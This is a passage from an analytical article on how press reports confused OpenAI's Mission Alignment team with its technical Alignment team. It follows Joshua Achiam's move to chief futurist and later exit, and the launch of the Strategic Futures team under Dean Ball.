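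By 16 September 2024, the paragraph was on a job board, in OpenAI's advertisement for a research manager on the Alignment team. That was nine days before Altman announced Achiam's post, so OpenAI cannot have written it for Mission Alignment and reused it later. Panda and Çıtak, or a report they relied on, probably looked up OpenAI's alignment team and found the Alignment team instead of Mission Alignment.

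The Alignment team does research on models. According to its advertisement, it aims to develop alignment techniques that improve rather than break as models become more capable, and ways for people to tell an AI what they want and supervise it in very complex situations. Its researchers look for laws that describe how alignment changes as a model gets more computing power and data, or as attackers get more resources. The team concentrates on risks that it "can quantify". Achiam said he had been thinking about risks that present safety frameworks might miss. Those would be hard to quantify.

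The Mission Alignment team and the Alignment team existed at the same time. Someone who had joined the Alignment team in January 2025 wrote in *Announcing*, a post about the launch of OpenAI's alignment research blog that December, that they had found more safety research at the company than they expected. In the blog's first post, OpenAI said it had "dedicated research teams for alignment and safety" but that many teams shared the work. Someone on the Mission Alignment team could therefore have helped with a technical project even if the team had no technical mandate.

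The Alignment team also kept hiring after February 2026. *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, an OpenAI advertisement open in June, offered $162,000 to $240,000 for someone to plan the team's projects, organise its events and fellowships, and pick up work that nobody else had time for. *Researcher, Alignment Science*, open the same month, was for a group that trains models to understand what users are really asking for, act on it within safety limits and report their own limitations honestly. The advertisement with the phrase about human values was still online in November. The two from June describe the work in new words, so somebody at OpenAI had been revising them, not just leaving old advertisements up as companies sometimes do.

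This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not close its technical alignment team in February, but it is no evidence that the team was doing well. Later that summer Axios cited a report in Wired that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". That report was more informative about the state of technical alignment at OpenAI than the end of Mission Alignment was.

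### The same mistake in October 2024

Mowshowitz had confused the two jobs in autumn 2024, before Panda and Çıtak did. In his correction, *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he treated the wrong job title as the easier of two mistakes to fix.

The more serious one concerned Achiam's opinions. Mowshowitz had read an old post by Achiam as a lecture telling effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible) that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real. After looking at many more of Achiam's statements, he concluded that Achiam clearly believed in the risk. Mowshowitz blamed himself for not searching for those statements earlier, and for trying to reach Achiam for comment in a way that failed.

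Together, the two mistakes falsely implied that the man OpenAI had put in charge of its models' safety did not think they could be dangerous. By the time Mowshowitz withdrew the misreading of the man's opinions, some people had already quoted it elsewhere.

Mowshowitz writes about OpenAI constantly and knows the difference between aligning a model and explaining a mission, yet he got the title wrong. A general news desk working from another outlet's story could make the same mistake much more easily. He made it sixteen months before the closure, when OpenAI had no closure to explain, so a misleading press statement about it can't be the cause. The most likely cause is the title itself, since most people who follow AI meet the word "alignment" only in its technical sense.

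Mowshowitz corrected the title, but wrote that both posts were important and that holding either would make a person's views important. He then devoted a long article to Achiam's views.

### Did OpenAI play the team down?

The reports that described the team as technical were probably wrong, but OpenAI's own description may have been incomplete. The company had been criticized over the end of Superalignment, so it had an obvious reason to call another team with "alignment" in its name a support function. Outsiders could not check the spokesperson's assurance about "similar work" because they did not know what the new roles were.

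OpenAI probably did not invent the modest description of the team when it closed, since the Forum profile had used similar language months earlier. But the profile was promotional copy for an event, so it may also have understated the team's work.

If OpenAI left out some of the team's work by calling it a "support function", it could have hidden questions the team raised about the company's conduct much more easily than technical research. Technical research would probably have left traces, such as papers, job advertisements or credits in the safety reports that accompany new models, and none of these has turned up for Mission Alignment. Private advice to executives leaves hardly any traces.

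Data Phoenix wrote that communicating a mission might "sound superficial", but that the team also had to ensure some aspects of safe and trustworthy AI development, for instance by checking that internal operations were consistent with the mission. This is plausible, and it would fit Altman's original request that Achiam get "all pieces (and culture) right". But Data Phoenix gave no source and no example of an operation that the team had examined or changed, and nobody has supported the claim so far. The words "safe and trustworthy" may come from the Alignment team's advertisement, although nothing in the advertisement resembles the part about internal operations.

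It is also unclear from OpenAI's statement why the work no longer needed a team if the members went on doing similar work. Çıtak wrote that OpenAI was spreading its safety and mission functions across research and product departments. In July Yicai similarly reported that safety staff had moved from an independent team into the business lines. Neither cited a source for this.

If they were right, the change would matter even for people who kept the same tasks. Someone whose own manager is responsible for a launch risks more by raising doubts about it than someone on a separate team whose head reports to the chief executive. Splitting up the team would do much less harm to the work of explaining the mission to new employees. So how much OpenAI lost by closing the team depends on which kind of work its members had been doing.

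### Where the work went

OpenAI has not said where it sent the team's members. Apart from Achiam's, only Jason Pruet's destination is known. Pruet, who was probably on the team, joined Achiam in his work as chief futurist. If most of the others moved to the Alignment team, that would be a good reason to reconsider the technical description, but there is no evidence either way.

Achiam announced his new role in a newsletter from OpenAI's Global Affairs department, which deals with public policy. He wrote that he and Pruet would look for what could go wrong with AI and give the public, scientists and policymakers the information to begin dealing with it early. They would also look for what was going right and try to speed it up. He planned to publish articles and research and to consult experts through the OpenAI Forum. He was interested in indirect effects, and gave the example of the World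 Wide Web, which led to online shopping but also made it possible to download a gun to a 3D printer.

Much of this was communication. OpenAI advertised Achiam's first Forum appearance in the role as a discussion of how research and "clear communication" could improve public understanding and policy. In April 2026 he took part in another Forum event with Altman and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet, on the day OpenAI released a policy blueprint about superintelligence. The host came from Global Affairs, according to OpenAI's transcript. In his recap of the San Francisco meeting that June, Pruet wrote that AI models were changing faster than people's understanding of how to use them.

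Achiam and Pruet visibly continued one part of the old team's job, explaining AI's impact to the public. No person or team has publicly taken over explaining the mission to employees. Outsiders would rarely notice such work, so the reassigned members or the human resources department may be doing it. OpenAI may also have let the work lapse.

In early July, Achiam announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month, after less than six months as chief futurist. According to Yicai's summary of his farewell post, he gave no specific reason but said he had considered the decision for a long time. He wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of AI's potential, so he could pursue the same mission outside a leading laboratory. OpenAI had not said whether anyone would succeed him.

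Reporters again described Achiam as one of the technical staff, or close to them. Yicai called his departure typical of an exodus of OpenAI's safety staff. Axios listed it with the exits of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, and counted them as losses to the safety and alignment teams. This was partly fair, because Achiam had spent years on safety research and still regarded his work as part of safety, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI had lost the man who aligned its models. Axios also reported that one source saw the wider run of executive departures as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership", though it did not connect that judgement with Achiam in particular.

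By then OpenAI had a new team, Strategic Futures, for some of the same questions. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported in June that Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would lead it from 6 July. The team would study the risks of the most advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies, governments and society relate to one another. Dina described this work as the politics of powerful AI, as opposed to its engineering.

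OpenAI announced Strategic Futures about three weeks before Achiam, its chief futurist, announced his exit. Ball started in the same week as Achiam's announcement. Nobody involved has publicly said that the team replaced Achiam. He may have told the company of his plans before it announced the team, or OpenAI may have wanted both the team and a chief futurist.

The subjects still overlap considerably. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, an advertisement for Ball's chief of staff, describes the team as a small group within Global Affairs that works "like an internal think tank" on how advanced AI could change policy, institutions and society over the long term. The team draws on law, economics and history, among other fields. The chief of staff would coordinate with OpenAI's safety and preparedness staff, which suggests that the company sees their work as separate from the team's.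 The job pays $250,000 to $280,000 and calls for organising and writing skills, while the Alignment team's researchers need experience with large machine-learning systems.

The team's output so far is similar. In November, Ball adapted a lecture he had given at Harvard into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), about where AI might lead in the long run and how people can keep control of their institutions. He told his Harvard audience that urgent problems, such as the software vulnerabilities AI systems had just found across the internet, would always threaten to crowd out such questions. Achiam had made a similar case at The Curve a year earlier, when he still led Mission Alignment. OpenAI published Ball's essay on its main website with a note that the views were his own.
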